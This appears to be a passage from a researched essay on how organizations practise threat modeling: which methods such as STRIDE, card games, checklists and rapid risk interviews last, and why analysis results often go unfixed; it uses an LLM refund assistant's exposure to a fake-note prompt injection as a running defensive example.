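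Later researchers have drawn different conclusions from an earlier paper by Bernsmed and Jaatun, which was also based on interviews at four Norwegian organizations. According to *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022), the paper found that practitioners see value in STRIDE despite the high manual effort. Theurich and colleagues cite it for the claim that people in practice often think threat modeling isn't worth the effort. Both summaries may be accurate, since people at four organizations need not agree, but quoting either as the view of practitioners in general would be a mistake.

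The Dutch interviews correct the 2018 picture in one respect. Some teams had begun to do threat modeling earlier in development and to repeat it more regularly, which made their sessions simpler and shorter. Ten hours on a diagram is therefore probably too high an estimate for a team that has done this before and kept its drawing. But few teams get this practice, and those that do threat modeling only once take as long as beginners. Sion and colleagues describe it as mostly a one-shot activity, partly because security teams are still working through a backlog of high-risk applications already in use.

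Developers still want threat modeling to take less effort. Seven people who work on the market-report system told Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues that templates, checklists, short training sessions and a connection to the ticket system where they already track their work would make them adopt it. They were saying what they expect would help, since they had read a report on the researchers' analyses but had not done one themselves.

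### When to stop

Agile teams normally agree on a "definition of done" so they know when a piece of work is finished. For a new feature, the definition might be that the code is written, a colleague has reviewed it and the tests pass. The teams in the 2018 study had no such definition for threat modeling, and the researchers couldn't supply one. One participant said the sessions helped to document defenses that existed only in people's heads, but that it was hard to know whether they had got everything out.

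In *Threat analysis of software systems* (2018), Tuma, Calikli and Scandariato compared 26 methods and found that they don't define their procedures precisely and lack ways to check the quality of the results. The researchers called for guidance on how many threats an analysis should identify, and in how much detail, to be good enough. Five years later, Theurich and colleagues still listed the lack of a definition of done as one of the challenges.

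Some Dutch teams stop when they have covered every element of the diagram. This stopping point depends on how the team draws the diagram, so a team can finish sooner by drawing fewer shapes. Other sessions end when nobody has anything new to add, which can mean the team has found the important threats or is tired. Participants in the 2018 study got bored, and some wanted to deal with the threats they had already found before discussing any more.

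A time limit keeps threat modeling from becoming boring. *Agile Threat Modelling*, a workshop guide from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, reports that agile teams who try the exhaustive approach usually have complaints such as "We never finished!" It recommends short, time-limited sessions, each on a different part of the system. *A Guide to Threat Modelling for Developers* similarly advises a team to start with the thinnest possible slice, "just what you are working on right now".

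At five minutes a question, a 90-minute session covers 18 questions. A team that holds one session per two-week sprint would need about 20 weeks to cover all 166, and by then the system would have changed. Reaching the time limit also doesn't show that the team has looked hard enough. The limit still makes sense for a team that would otherwise put off the analysis entirely, since the team would at least answer 18 questions.

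Another idea is to make security part of the definition of done for every feature. Türpe and Poller, whose work Cruzes and colleagues summarize, examined this option for Scrum, a widely used way of organizing agile work. They also considered fixing security problems as they turn up and adding security tasks to the team's list of planned work. They found all three inadequate. Fixing problems as they turn up rarely improves security much, planned security tasks have to compete with features, and a security requirement in the definition of done is hard to verify. For threat modeling, such a requirement is also circular, because the team would already need to know when a threat model is finished.

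A team can at least record which questions it hasn't asked, which matters most when the team finds nothing. In the 2018 study, teams with a well-thought-out design tended to conclude from an uneventful session that the product was secure enough and that they could stop worrying. The same researchers had seen something similar among students who played a card game based on STRIDE. Students who found little in part of the deck were reluctant to look at the rest and considered themselves finished anyway.

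Finding nothing may mean that the design is good or that the team searched badly, and even a thorough search misses some threats. But a team that finds nothing after asking 72 of 166 questions has much weaker evidence of a good design than a team that has asked them all. The record would also help with the opposite reaction. Sion and colleagues describe how, when a security test turns up no problems, the testers write a very short report and the people who paid for the test may think they wasted their money.

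## Expertise, ownership and follow-up

A team that finds 14 hours for its 166 questions also needs someone to suggest the analysis, someone in the room who knows enough about attacks to answer the questions, and someone to change the system afterwards. In a large company, these are often different people with different managers.

Verreydt and colleagues give the fullest account of how organizations arrange this. Between August 2022 and February 2023, they interviewed 13 people in ten sessions at seven Dutch organizations in finance, transport, energy, government and the marine sector. Each has thousands of employees, and software development is not its main business. The Dutch National Cyber Security Center paid for the study and supplied the first contacts. The researchers avoid percentages because figures from so few people would look more precise than they are.

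All 13 worked in security, and most were advocates of threat modeling in their organizations. None came from an organization that had tried it and given up. Developers and product owners (the people who decide what a team works on next) appear only in the security staff's stories. Advocates may exaggerate the benefits and blame other people when things go wrong, but these described many problems, including shortcomings of their own departments, so they don't seem to have been giving a sales pitch.

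### Who starts it

At most of the seven organizations, security staff had introduced threat modeling in the previous five or six years. They had typically worked as penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. They had heard about threat modeling, read about it, and learned by doing it.

A development team normally has to ask for a threat modeling session. The security staff advertise the service, sometimes with a workshop or a passing mention ("tell them once, let it simmer"). They rarely make sessions compulsory, because they expect teams would then just tick boxes.

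Waiting for requests reaches only teams that already worry about attackers, because a team that has never thought about them doesn't know it needs help. At the shop, the refund assistant's developers would have to suspect that trusting email was a problem before anyone helped them look into it.

Security staff can get around this by approaching the teams behind high-risk applications themselves. But the backlog of applications already in use takes up time they would otherwise spend on new designs. One interviewee said they were "catching up now first". Sessions held this late can reveal what another interviewee called "quite insurmountable problems in the software". Other teams cause the delay by asking for a threat model two weeks before a deadline.

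The interviewees did have examples of early analysis. In one, an organization did threat modeling while it was still buying a piece of software, and the interviewees believe this later prevented a ransomware attack. The study gives no details that would let an outsider check this.

### Who can lead it

The usual session includes the development team, the product owner, an architect and a facilitator from the security team. There are too few facilitators. One interviewee said they lacked the capacity "because we just have so many development teams".

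The organizations had tried to train teams to do threat modeling on their own. Their introductions ranged from two or three slides to a 45-minute talk, and some also handed out learning materials, which one interviewee doubted anyone read. Another didn't expect teams to manage "completely independently any time soon". A more optimistic colleague thought a team could do 95 percent of the work alone after seeing it done once, but would miss the 5 percent that only security experts notice.

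How much this matters depends on what is in the 5 percent. For the refund assistant, 5 percent of the 35 questions is about two. If one of them leads to the fake manager's note, the team has missed its most serious problem. Developers could easily miss it. One of the seven who work on the market-report system told Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues that prompt injection was "a real eye-opener", and that the team wouldn't have noticed on its own that data could leak through cloud services.

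The Dutch interviewees also insisted that a team can't really do threat modeling wrong and that the main thing is to start. This makes sense if the purpose is to teach developers to think about attacks, which many interviewees counted as a major benefit. It is harder to reconcile with the missing 5 percent, because a team trying to secure a particular system can do it wrong by overlooking an attack that somebody later uses.

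Training more facilitators is slow too, according to the longer report by Sion and colleagues, because facilitators need to know about security and be able to adapt each session to the people in it. The Norwegian study by Cruzes and colleagues shows why sessions need adapting. Experienced members took over some meetings while the others said less. One product owner was very helpful but kept the discussion on his own view of the system. Some people couldn't join in because they didn't know the part of the diagram under discussion.

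The researcher who led those meetings helped by steering the teams toward the places where threats were most likely. Earlier authors had warned that bringing in experts slows development, so this result surprised Cruzes and colleagues, who now recommend that a security expert lead the meetings. The recommendation is plausible, but no team tried the meetings without an expert.

Outdated documentation makes the shortage worse because the facilitator has to start the session by correcting the diagram. Sometimes the security team draws a first version beforehand, which takes even more of its limited time.

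### What happens to the list

After a session at one of the Dutch organizations, the facilitator usually writes a report with the diagram, the threats, the existing defenses and some recommendations. After that, the development team is mostly on its own. The security team follows up on only a few severe problems.

Whether the team fixes anything depends largely on the product owner. Sion and colleagues quote an interviewee on teams that "just ticked the box" and explained that their product owner didn't find the recommendations exciting enough at the moment. The interviewees thought these teams had too much else to do, rather than that they were indifferent to security.

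A team that is willing to fix a threat may still need other people's help. If an outside company hosts the software, a fix can require a support ticket followed by long email exchanges and phone calls. Within the organization, a fix may undo another team's earlier decision. One interviewee thought that people assuming another team will deal with a threat was a bigger problem than people drawing their diagrams differently.

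This could easily happen at the shop. Suppose the assistant's developers discover the fake-note attack and recommend that the refund service check every payment. A different team runs that service, and nobody from that team came to the session. The developers think they have passed the problem on, but the other team sees a suggestion in somebody else's report.

A manager above both teams could settle the matter. But managers rarely attended the sessions at the Dutch organizations, and several interviewees said management didn't follow up consistently. Some managers stay away because they expect the discussion to be too technical, and then receive a report that is hard to understand without someone to explain it.

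In the Norwegian study, the threats often didn't become tasks. Participants in the meetings said little about how likely or harmful each threat was, or what to do about it, because that would have taken too long. Cruzes and colleagues therefore asked each team's security champion to turn the threats into a list of risks afterwards. A security champion is a team member, usually a developer, who looks after security without being a specialist. The champions weren't comfortable writing the risks down, and the researchers sometimes had to ask many times. Most teams didn't make time to help the champions.

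Part of the difficulty was that many threats concerned features the team considered finished, and members didn't know when they would work on those features again. The team also lost ideas during the meetings. While ranking their assets, people discussed how the system protected them, but nobody recorded these defenses because the exercise was about assets.

Penetration tests are the closest thing the Dutch organizations have to regular follow-up. Testers tend to find the same weaknesses again if the team hasn't fixed them. But these tests need a working system, so they can't replace follow-up while the design is still easy to change.

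### Who pays and who benefits

A team can neglect its list without being careless or lazy. The refund assistant can again serve as an example, with invented figures. The analysis and the extra checks in the refund service take 60 hours, which costs €6,000 at €100 an hour. The checks make the fake-note attack impossible. Without them, fraudsters have a 10 percent chance of discovering the attack within a year and taking €200,000.

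The expected saving is 10 percent of €200,000, or €20,000, so the shop gains a net €14,000 by doing the work. The developers' calculation is different because the stolen money doesn't come out of their budget. If their share of the damage, in overtime and disrupted plans, is a tenth of the total, their expected saving is €2,000 and their cost is €6,000. They will also deliver some other feature a week or two late, which everyone will notice.

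More generally, let *c* be the cost of the work, *p* the chance of the attack that the work prevents, and *L* the loss from that attack. The organization gains when *pL* is greater than *c*. If the team bears only a share *s* of the loss, it gains only when *spL* is greater than *c*. In this example, the team would have to bear more than 30 percent of the loss to gain from the work.

The organization may be in the same position toward its customers. If the assistant sends a customer's home address to a stranger, the customer suffers much of the harm. *Security Incentivization* (Rass, Pinzger and colleagues, 2026) cites game-theoretic work that found companies may have no natural incentive to invest in security when their customers won't pay more for a secure product.

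A manager who wants to reward good security work also has trouble recognizing it. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the team has closed the hole, and a year goes by without fraud. A year without fraud was certain if the team closed the hole, but it was also 90 percent likely if the team did nothing, so her confidence should rise only to about 53 percent.

The Dutch interviewees know this problem well. One called the value of threat modeling "an article of faith" and described the security staff as members of "the threat modeling church". Some tell managers success stories. One suggested checking whether a later penetration test finds anything that the threat model missed. This would be a useful measure of how good the analysis was, but it wouldn't show which attacks the fixes had prevented.

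Rass and colleagues tested whether developers pay more attention to security when someone measures it and gives them credit. They split 14 teams, 84 students in all, from a university software course into two groups. Both groups had the same grading scheme, except that teams in one group earned bonus points when automatic scanners found fewer security problems per line of their code than in the previous round. The teams with the security bonus had significantly fewer problems per line (*p* = 0.034), mainly in the parts of the software that run on the server.

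So a visible reward can change what developers do, at least when they are students working for a better grade. The scheme would be hard to copy for threat modeling because a scanner can count flaws in code but not attacks that a team foresaw and prevented through design. Giving teams points for each threat they found would encourage long lists of trivial threats, while rewarding them for having few open threats would discourage them from looking.

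### Ability, opportunity or motivation

These obstacles could mean that developers don't know how to do the work, don't get the chance, or don't want to. Larios-Vargas, Elazhary and colleagues (2022) sorted developers' reasons in nearly this way in *DASP*, for which they interviewed 19 engineers and nine security specialists from 25 companies in 2021. They based their questions on a behavioral science model in which people do something only if they have the capability, opportunity and motivation. Opportunity includes time, tools and the example set by colleagues.

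The interviews yielded 33 drivers, meaning things that have to happen or change before developers adopt security practices. The paper arranges them in seven groups:

- an organizational security culture
- making adoption easier for developers
- understanding risks, benefits and trade-offs
- information about the context, such as the industry and the type of application
- reasons for restrictions on tools and processes
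- support while writing code
- security skills

Larios-Vargas and colleagues link each driver to at least one of the three conditions. A tally of their descriptions gives 22 drivers linked to opportunity, 18 to motivation and nine to capability. These total more than the 33 drivers because many are linked to two conditions.

Opportunity seems to be the main constraint, but that depends on how the paper classifies what developers need. It counts security education, learning resources and communities where practitioners learn from each other as opportunities, although developers need them because they lack knowledge. Moving those three to capability changes the count to 19 for opportunity, 18 for motivation and 12 for capability.

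A count of drivers also doesn't show how strong each one is. All 28 interviewees brought up whether the people around them take security seriously, and all 28 brought up skills such as communication, which count as capability. These numbers partly reflect the interview guide, which asked about each condition directly. The study covers security practices in general and doesn't single out threat modeling.

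The German interviews provide a second check. Mattukat and colleagues put 34 mentions of difficulties under processes and organization, 32 under complexity and only five under knowledge and staff. The last count may understate lack of ability, because one of the remarks under complexity, that a developer can't handle everything about security on the side, is also about ability. The researchers add that several interviewees implied a lack of experts. One manager said outright that the company had no security expert and that people had picked up what they knew along the way.

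None of these studies measures which constraint matters most, but it probably changes along the way. Before and during a session, the main constraint seems to be ability, because most teams can't lead one and must wait for someone who can. Afterwards it is opportunity, since a team may know what to fix and still not get the time or another team's cooperation. Motivation suffers when people see that nobody acts on the results. If this is right, a company that only trains its developers will get more lists of threats but not many more fixes.

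### Champions, coaching, hired experts and tickets

Security champions are meant to help with both constraints by bringing some security knowledge into the team and reminding it of unfinished work. In the Norwegian study, they drew the diagrams, scheduled the meetings, wrote down the threats and were supposed to follow up the risks. Cruzes and colleagues call them very important to the process. But they had to be asked many times for the list of risks, so the role doesn't guarantee follow-up.

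How someone becomes a security champion may matter. *Facilitating Security Champions in software projects* draws on a survey of 73 champions and 11 interviews at a large Norwegian software company. Volunteers and people the company had assigned differed in their motivations and in how they understood the role. The company also had trouble introducing champions to the role, communicating with them and training them. *Care and Feeding of Your Security Champion*, a case study of the role in agile teams, recommends that every team have a champion "to lean on when the ride gets rough".

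The number supporters of champions often cite is weak evidence. ITPro's *Agile development has a security problem* reports a claim, based on BSIMM assessments, that teams with champions score 25 percent higher on average than teams without. But BSIMM assessors score companies, not individual teams. A company that takes security seriously is also more likely both to appoint champions and to do the other things that raise its score.

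Security champions can make their colleagues less careful. Larios-Vargas and colleagues found that developers usually ignore security or delegate it once someone on the team has a security role. If only the champion thinks about attacks, the refund assistant's other developers won't notice when a new feature makes one possible.

Some evidence supports coaching. Cruzes and colleagues say their regular talks with the champions helped the champions acquire the skills they needed. The company planned to continue threat modeling, but the researchers think the company might never have started without them, and they did not yet know whether the practice would last once they stopped helping.

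A coach doesn't have to be a security specialist. Larios-Vargas and colleagues cite research by Weir and colleagues in which security workshops seemed to work better when managers led them than when developers or security specialists did. This doesn't fit well with the advice to put an expert in charge. Managers may have done better because they can give people time to deal with attacks, even though they know less about them.

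Hiring an outside expert is the quickest way to fill a gap in knowledge. One Dutch organization did this when it introduced threat modeling, and an interviewee there followed the expert for three months, "almost like a shadow". The expert could also question habits that insiders took for granted. The interviewee found this very helpful, but it is a single case.

Yskout, Heyman and colleagues (2020), in *Threat modeling: from infancy to maturity*, show how much of an expert's time a full analysis takes. They looked at 20 projects that Toreon, a Belgian company specializing in threat modeling, carried out for nine customers between 2014 and 2019. The experts spent an average of about 69 hours on each project. In one project where everyone already knew the process, they spent 45 hours:

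| Work | With the customer's staff | Expert working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Kick-off meeting | 3 | |
| Drawing the system | 7 | 8 |
| Finding threats | 8 | 8 |
| Preparing and checking the report | | 8 |
| Review meeting | 3 | |
| Total hours | 21 | 24 |

The experts did more than half of their work outside the meetings, so a facilitator who only leads the session does less than half of what they did. They went over the diagram and the threats again because people tend to overlook parts of the system in lively sessions.

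The figures also help explain the shortage. A specialist who works 1,600 hours a year could complete about 23 projects of average length. An organization with 200 development teams would need almost nine such specialists to give each team one analysis a year. Internal facilitators can use a lighter process and spend fewer hours on each team. The paper comes partly from Toreon, which sells this service, and partly from the same university group that did the Dutch interviews, so it isn't a fully independent source.

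The easiest remedy is to record each threat in the system where the team already tracks its work, which directly addresses follow-up. The developers of the market-report system had asked for this, and they also wanted everyone to know who is responsible for each threat. One of them told Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues that the connection to their tickets alone "would make a huge difference".

Neither they nor the Dutch organizations had tried it. One Dutch interviewee had considered having a tool create the tickets automatically but feared it would open ten thousand. A person would have to choose which threats get a ticket, which again takes expertise. The tickets would also compete with new features for the product owner's attention. But if the extra checks in the refund service have their own ticket, assigned to the team that runs the service, the product owner has to decide whether to do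 the work or put it off, and the other developers can see the decision.

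## Which methods lasted and why

Facilitators are scarce, so a threat modeling method can spread only if people can use it without its inventor's help. It is also reasonable to say a method has lasted if teams still use it years after it came out, with neither its author nor a researcher present. Sessions with a facilitator from the company's own security team count, because she is an ordinary user of the method too.

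Some well-known methods seem to be little used in practice. Cruzes and colleagues note that misuse cases, attack trees and problem frames are among the most common techniques in the research literature. But when Jamil, ben Othmane and Valani interviewed 11 security experts for *Threat Modeling of Cyber-Physical Systems in Practice* (2021), one reported using attack trees and none reported using problem frames. The same paper cites a review of 54 publications on threat modeling, only two of which included a trial of the method on real applications.

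A pilot led by researchers and sales of a card deck both show interest in a method. Practitioners' accounts of what their teams do now would be better evidence of whether the method lasted, but there are few of them.

### STRIDE became a list of prompts

STRIDE is the clearest example of a method that lasted. More than twenty years after it first appeared, security staff at the Dutch organizations that Verreydt and colleagues studied named it more often than any other method. One said they had chosen it "mainly because it's very easy to explain and very accessible".

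But these organizations often use only the six words. They let development teams decide how to do the analysis, and the teams don't necessarily work through the table that pairs each kind of element with its threats.

STRIDE also ranks first in a survey of more than 60 organizations, but accounts of the survey differ on how many use it. IriusRisk's *2024-2025 State of Threat Modeling Report* puts STRIDE at 88 percent and adds that most companies blend it with parts of at least three other methods. Shostack + Friends Blog's *State of Threat Modeling 2024-2025* describes the 88 percent as respondents who selected STRIDE as part of their company's strategy. But a forum post about the same survey, Threat Modeling Connect's *Do you use STRIDE (like most of us do)?*, puts the share who use it at about a third. Both figures could be right if the lower one counts only companies where STRIDE is the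 main method, but that is a guess.

Threat Modeling Connect, a practitioners' community, ran the survey with support from IriusRisk, which sells threat modeling software. The survey had more than 50 questions and probably took an hour, according to the community's *The First-Ever State of Threat Modeling Report is Here*. People who finish a survey that long probably care about threat modeling more than most people do.

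The replies to the forum post are more informative than the percentages. One practitioner's team applies STRIDE to every element. Another has had success finding one threat per letter as a first pass. A third never had much luck explaining STRIDE to developers. He leaves denial of service to the infrastructure team and deals with repudiation by checking that the system keeps logs. He prefers to discuss the other four letters as confidentiality, integrity, authentication and authorization, which developers already know.

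For the refund assistant, one threat per letter means six questions instead of 35. At five minutes each, they take half an hour instead of almost three hours. The elevation of privilege prompt could well lead the team to the fake manager's note. The denial of service prompt would probably make them think of the flood of junk email, and they would then go on to the next letter without considering the bookkeeping entry that lets a customer claim a refund twice.

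*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) takes the strict view that free-form brainstorming isn't STRIDE, because only pairing elements with threats makes the method systematic. By that standard, much of what practitioners call STRIDE keeps only the method's vocabulary.

People also use the vocabulary loosely. A team at the UK Ministry of Justice that builds a tool for making online forms records each threat on a short template: who might act, what is at stake, the type of threat, what happens, a score, a decision and a ticket. *Threat modelling of MoJ forms a light touch approach* (2023) gives the example of somebody publishing a form without a password and accidentally revealing a new policy. The team filed this under repudiation, although it is plainly information disclosure. The wrong label did not stop the team from scoring the threat, opening a ticket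 and changing the product so that forms published for testing must have a password.

### The card game

Shostack created the card game Elevation of Privilege in 2010, after hearing the researcher Laurie Williams describe a security estimation game called Protection Poker. His aim, he explains in Shostack's *Elevation of Privilege*, was to draw in people who aren't security practitioners. The deck has a suit for each STRIDE threat, and Agile Stationery's *Elevation of Privilege (EoP) Threat Modeling Card Game*, a page from a company that sells the cards, gives the rules:

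1. Draw a diagram of the system.
2. Deal the deck to three to six players.
3. Start with the three of tampering. Each player in turn plays a card, reads it, announces the threat and records it.
4. The highest card in the suit that was led wins the round, unless someone plays an elevation of privilege card, which is a trump.

A player with a card about altered data might point to the flow that carries the assistant's payment instruction and ask who could change the amount. The players end up with a list of threats, as in an ordinary STRIDE session, but they don't have to think up every attack themselves.

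There are signs that people play the game without Shostack. In *Elevation of Privilege In The Time of Cholera, Redux*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he says he discovered that two people at the Financial Times had written about playing it remotely. Vaniea (2016), in *Elevation of Privilege Game*, set it as a tutorial exercise at the University of Edinburgh. Shostack's page *Elevation of Privilege Game* lists a 2024 book about the game by Brett Crawley. Only the Financial Times example clearly involves a working team, and it is a single report.

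The Norwegian researchers who later introduced STRIDE at a company had already tried the Elevation of Privilege game with several student teams building software with agile methods. Their paper, *Understanding challenges to adoption of the Microsoft Elevation of Privilege game* (2018), begins with anecdotal evidence that real development projects had rarely used it. The game helped the students discuss and learn about security, and the researchers concluded that it could raise a team's interest in the subject.

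The game did much less for the software, and the researchers saw no effect on design or implementation choices. Some students played before they knew what their design would look like. They needed a security expert to explain the hints on the cards, and they stopped before the end of the deck. Their score sheets had few details, they didn't know what to do with the results, and nobody followed up on them. The researchers also concluded that playing in every sprint would take too much time.

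Cruzes and colleagues list these findings together with results from student trials of Protection Poker, so some of their other observations could come from either game. For example, they report that customers told some groups to drop security and concentrate on features.

Students may be a poor guide to professionals, because nobody has to deal with the software after the course ends. The researchers also think a system must be fairly complex before the game is worth the effort. But the professional teams in the later study had similar trouble with unfinished diagrams and neglected results, so the students' inexperience can't be the whole explanation.

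Cornucopia, a similar game from OWASP, had a mixed reception too. Shostack + Friends Blog (2016) quotes an account of a classroom trial in which one group played and another did not, with quizzes before and after. Students found the activity useful and wanted more like it, but the game was "not easy to understand".

*Agile Threat Modeling*, from the security consultancy Secodis, describes games like Elevation of Privilege as a good starting point but too generic to replace a comprehensive approach. The criticism is a little unfair to Elevation of Privilege, because its players apply each card to a diagram of their own system. Still, there is much better evidence that the game has lasted as a way to teach threat modeling than that any team plays it regularly.

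### Checklists and half-hour interviews

A tailored checklist is a way to reuse an earlier analysis. Someone collects the threats that keep turning up in a company's systems and rewrites them as questions, which developers then answer whenever they change something. One of the practitioners on the Threat Modeling Connect forum has product managers or engineers do this for each piece of planned work. For a change to an API, the interface through which other programs use a service, there are four yes-or-no questions:

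- Does the change add a new endpoint, meaning a new address that other programs can call?
- Does the endpoint handle sensitive data?
- Can the public reach it?
- Does the code depart from the standard way of checking who the caller is and what they may do?

The answers become the threat model, and the team can use them to decide whether to draw a diagram and analyze further. This should take minutes. Adding delivery changes to the refund assistant would get at least one "yes". A new language model would get four "no" answers, so the checklist would miss this change, as would a look at the diagram.

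Checklists seem to have lasted, and the users described in two studies didn't need a researcher to get started. Some of the open-source developers interviewed by Kaur and colleagues had written their own lists of threats common to their software, and others kept one in their heads. One of the 11 experts in the study by Jamil and colleagues, who works for a company that builds ground vehicles, uses a questionnaire to decide whether a software change alters the ranking of known threats.

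A checklist's weakness is that it contains only threats somebody has already thought of. A Dutch interviewee noticed the same problem with worked examples in training. Teams repeated exactly what the example showed them, and at that point, the interviewee said, "you can also just give them a checklist".

A short risk interview is instead a way to decide how much attention a system deserves. Mozilla's *Rapid Risk Assessment* describes one that typically takes about 30 minutes, and warns that it is not a security review or a full threat model. The interview focuses on what a service is worth and what a failure would do to the organization, and does not analyze the service's defenses.

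An outside summary, also titled *Rapid Risk Assessment*, gives the steps. Participants list and classify the important data the service handles. They then ask what would happen if each item leaked, became wrong or became unavailable, and rate each impact low, medium, high or maximum. They don't estimate likelihood directly. A service with a high or maximum rating may need deeper analysis. The method suits simple services, so a complex one that several teams manage has to be split up first.

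Suppose the shop's developers did this for the refund assistant. Their list would include customers' addresses, order records and payment instructions. Payment instructions would get a high rating because false ones could cost the shop a lot of money. After half an hour, the developers would know that the assistant needs a proper threat model, though they might not have thought of any attacks.

*Assessing Security Risk* says in the present tense that Mozilla's security staff assess risk this way, which is good evidence that the people who designed the method use it. The outside summary shows only that others know about it. The method would meet the test only if a second organization used the interview regularly.

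Cisco also designed its own short method. Its paper *Risk Triage and Prototyping in Information Security Engagements* explains that existing assessment methods took hours, days or even months, and the company wanted one that its staff could complete within a few minutes. That two companies did this suggests real demand for short methods, although neither method spread widely.

### Threat modeling attached to each change

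Teams can also save time by analyzing changes as developers plan them. Agile teams often describe planned work as user stories, short statements of what a user should be able to do. The design software company Autodesk has published a handbook for threat modeling every story. A team first makes a baseline threat model of the whole system. Developers then consider whether each story affects security, and if it does, they flag it so someone can update the model. The time required depends on the story, and the output is an updated model plus tickets for whatever needs fixing.

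A handbook describes how a company wants its teams to work, which may differ from what they do. Jamil and colleagues provide better evidence. One of their experts does threat modeling within a version of Scrum. Another fully analyzes each new system but afterwards examines only new components and the ones they affect. A third checks the source code's version history for changes, then periodically discusses with the architect what those changes mean for the threat model.

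Eight of the 11 had some process for keeping threat models up to date, though no two processes were quite alike. Some admitted they did it only as a formality, to get their system to the next phase. The Dutch organizations seldom repeated an analysis, although almost everyone there agreed that they should. Change-by-change modeling has therefore lasted among some specialists, but it is far from normal practice.

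### Cards for privacy

LINDDUN, the privacy counterpart to STRIDE, has seven kinds of threat: linkability, identifiability, non-repudiation, detectability, disclosure of information, unawareness and non-compliance. Non-repudiation reverses STRIDE, which treats repudiation as the threat. The shop wants a record proving that a customer asked for a refund, but the same kind of record can threaten privacy, because a customer may have good reason to want to deny a purchase.

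LINDDUN GO, which researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium published in 2020, is a lighter, card-based version of LINDDUN. The team diagrams its system, and participants take turns drawing a card. Each card describes a privacy threat and where in a system it tends to arise, and lists questions for deciding whether it applies. The team writes down the threats that apply. The time this takes depends on how many cards the team gets through.

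There is little evidence that LINDDUN GO has lasted. One of the 11 cyber-physical experts and one of the open-source developers used LINDDUN, but neither is known to have used the LINDDUN GO cards. Some practitioners who wanted privacy prompts added them to a game they already had. The security newsletter tl;dr sec describes a speaker who added a privacy suit to Elevation of Privilege, with cards on topics such as withdrawn consent and personal data that outside services fail to delete. He then learned that several people from the security company F-Secure had been making their own privacy extension.

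*TRACE* uses LINDDUN to argue that a threat model works best when its categories match the kind of risk. That may be true, but people also seem to prefer adding categories to a familiar method over learning a new one.

### Where the heavier methods survive

PASTA, the Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis, has seven stages that connect simulated attacks to a company's business goals. Specialists still use it, but as a second choice. The Dutch organizations use it as needed, and one of the 11 cyber-physical experts reported using it.

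*ThreatForest* (2026) explains that the steps in an attack tree join through AND if the attacker needs all of them, or through OR if any one is enough. At the shop, the attacker's goal might be to collect a refund they aren't owed. They could persuade the assistant with a fake note or claim the same unrecorded refund twice, so those branches join through OR. Taking a refund on a stranger's order might require both a forged address and a fake note, so those steps join through AND. The tree shows this combination, which the STRIDE table misses.

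Attack trees require somebody to draw a tree for every attacker goal worth worrying about, so they have lasted mostly as an addition to other methods, or with individuals who like them. A practitioner on the Threat Modeling Connect forum starts with STRIDE, then uses attack trees to explore spoofing and elevation of privilege. The expert in the cyber-physical study chose them because they cover every point where an attack could begin.

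OCTAVE, from Carnegie Mellon University, assesses the threats to an organization's assets, such as its computers. Cisco rejected it because asset-focused methods adapted badly to judging a project's risks. None of the 11 experts reported using it. If OCTAVE survives, it is probably among people who assess risk for a whole organization rather than in software teams.

Heavier threat modeling fits best in cyber-physical systems, where software controls machinery such as cars or industrial plants. Jamil and colleagues interviewed 11 experts from security consultancies, software companies and manufacturers. Six used STRIDE, which surprised the researchers because it deals with threats to computer systems and not with what happens when a machine goes wrong. Two used EVITA, a method from the car industry, or a variant of it.

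Most of the experts combined methods. Those with a background in control systems typically added an analysis of how physical parts could fail and how serious each failure would be. One combined ISA/IEC 62443, a standard for industrial control systems, with his own experience. Several thought that each method shows different weaknesses, so using more than one gives a fuller list, even though it means doing much of the work twice. They had good reason to do the extra work, since an attack on a plant could cause an explosion.

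Even here, the method seems to matter less than the person. When asked what determines the quality of a threat model, one expert answered "the expert, nothing else". Managers sometimes order threat models from more than one expert, especially after a hack. The people who use heavier methods are mostly paid to do so. The researchers had hoped that some participants would analyze a sample system for the study, but the participants declined, partly because it would have taken too much time.

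### Why the light methods survived

The simplest explanation is that the methods that lasted are easy to start using, but that alone can't explain much. *TRACE* lists ease of starting among STRIDE's strengths, and Mozilla designed its interview to take half an hour. Elevation of Privilege is also free to download and comes with instructions, yet the evidence that people use it regularly is weak.

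Ease of teaching is a more plausible explanation for why STRIDE lasted, and the Dutch interviewee said they chose the method for that reason. But the interviewee was a security specialist, and a method that is easy for a specialist to explain may not be easy for a developer to apply. The students couldn't make sense of the card game's hints without an expert, and at least one practitioner gave up explaining STRIDE to developers.

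The fit with existing tools could mean that a method works with whatever a team already has. Threat Modeling Connect's *What's in your threat modeling toolbox?* reports that most survey respondents still rely on generic tools, such as whiteboards and shared documents, and STRIDE needs nothing more. The fit could also mean that threat modeling software keeps the method in use. OWASP's Threat Dragon, for instance, suggests stock STRIDE threats for each shape a user draws but doesn't produce attack trees. Some practitioners credit such software with STRIDE's popularity, but the software can't be the main reason in the Netherlands, where teams generally avoided using it in sessions except for simple drawings.

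The biggest reason some methods lasted is that teams can benefit from using only part of them. A team can consider four of STRIDE's six threat categories, find one threat in each category, or apply the whole table, and still say it used STRIDE. It can also draw one attack tree and stop. But a team that stops after the third stage of a seven-stage method has little to show for its time. Being usable in part also explains how STRIDE could become the most popular method even though teams stopped using much of its original procedure.

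Habit and publicity probably helped too. Microsoft backed STRIDE, and Shostack covered it in a book, the kind of literature the Dutch security staff learned from. They might never have heard of a method with better results but no large company backing it.

A less flattering explanation is that light methods last because they take little effort and find few threats. Finding 80 threats disrupts a team's schedule in a way that finding three does not. This explanation fits the student trials, where playing the game changed nothing in the software, and the experts who update their threat models as a formality.

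Companies also notice the hours a method takes more easily than the attacks it prevents, which over time favors quick methods whether or not they work. For example, DREAD, a scoring scheme that accompanied STRIDE, was "deprecated for subjectivity" according to *TRACE*, yet one of the 11 experts still reported using it. DREAD has lasted by the test used here, but this is not evidence that its scores are sound.

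The Ministry of Justice team changed its product after filling in a short template. Elaborate reference material isn't obviously better. Yskout and colleagues observe that experts rely on their own experience instead of systematically consulting the available catalogs of attacks. They also describe the state of practice, even after twenty years of STRIDE, as largely "whiteboard hacking".

A light method can also find more threats across a company while finding fewer in each system. In an invented example, suppose a thorough analysis finds 80 percent of a system's serious threats, but only one team in ten does it. A light method finds 30 percent, and half the teams use it. If every system has the same number of serious threats, the thorough method finds 8 percent of the company's total and the light one 15 percent. The light method would lose its advantage if it found less than 16 percent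 of the threats in each system. It would also be the wrong choice for a system where a single missed threat could kill someone, which is why the vehicle and plant experts put up with doing the work twice.

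## Whether skipping is a mistake

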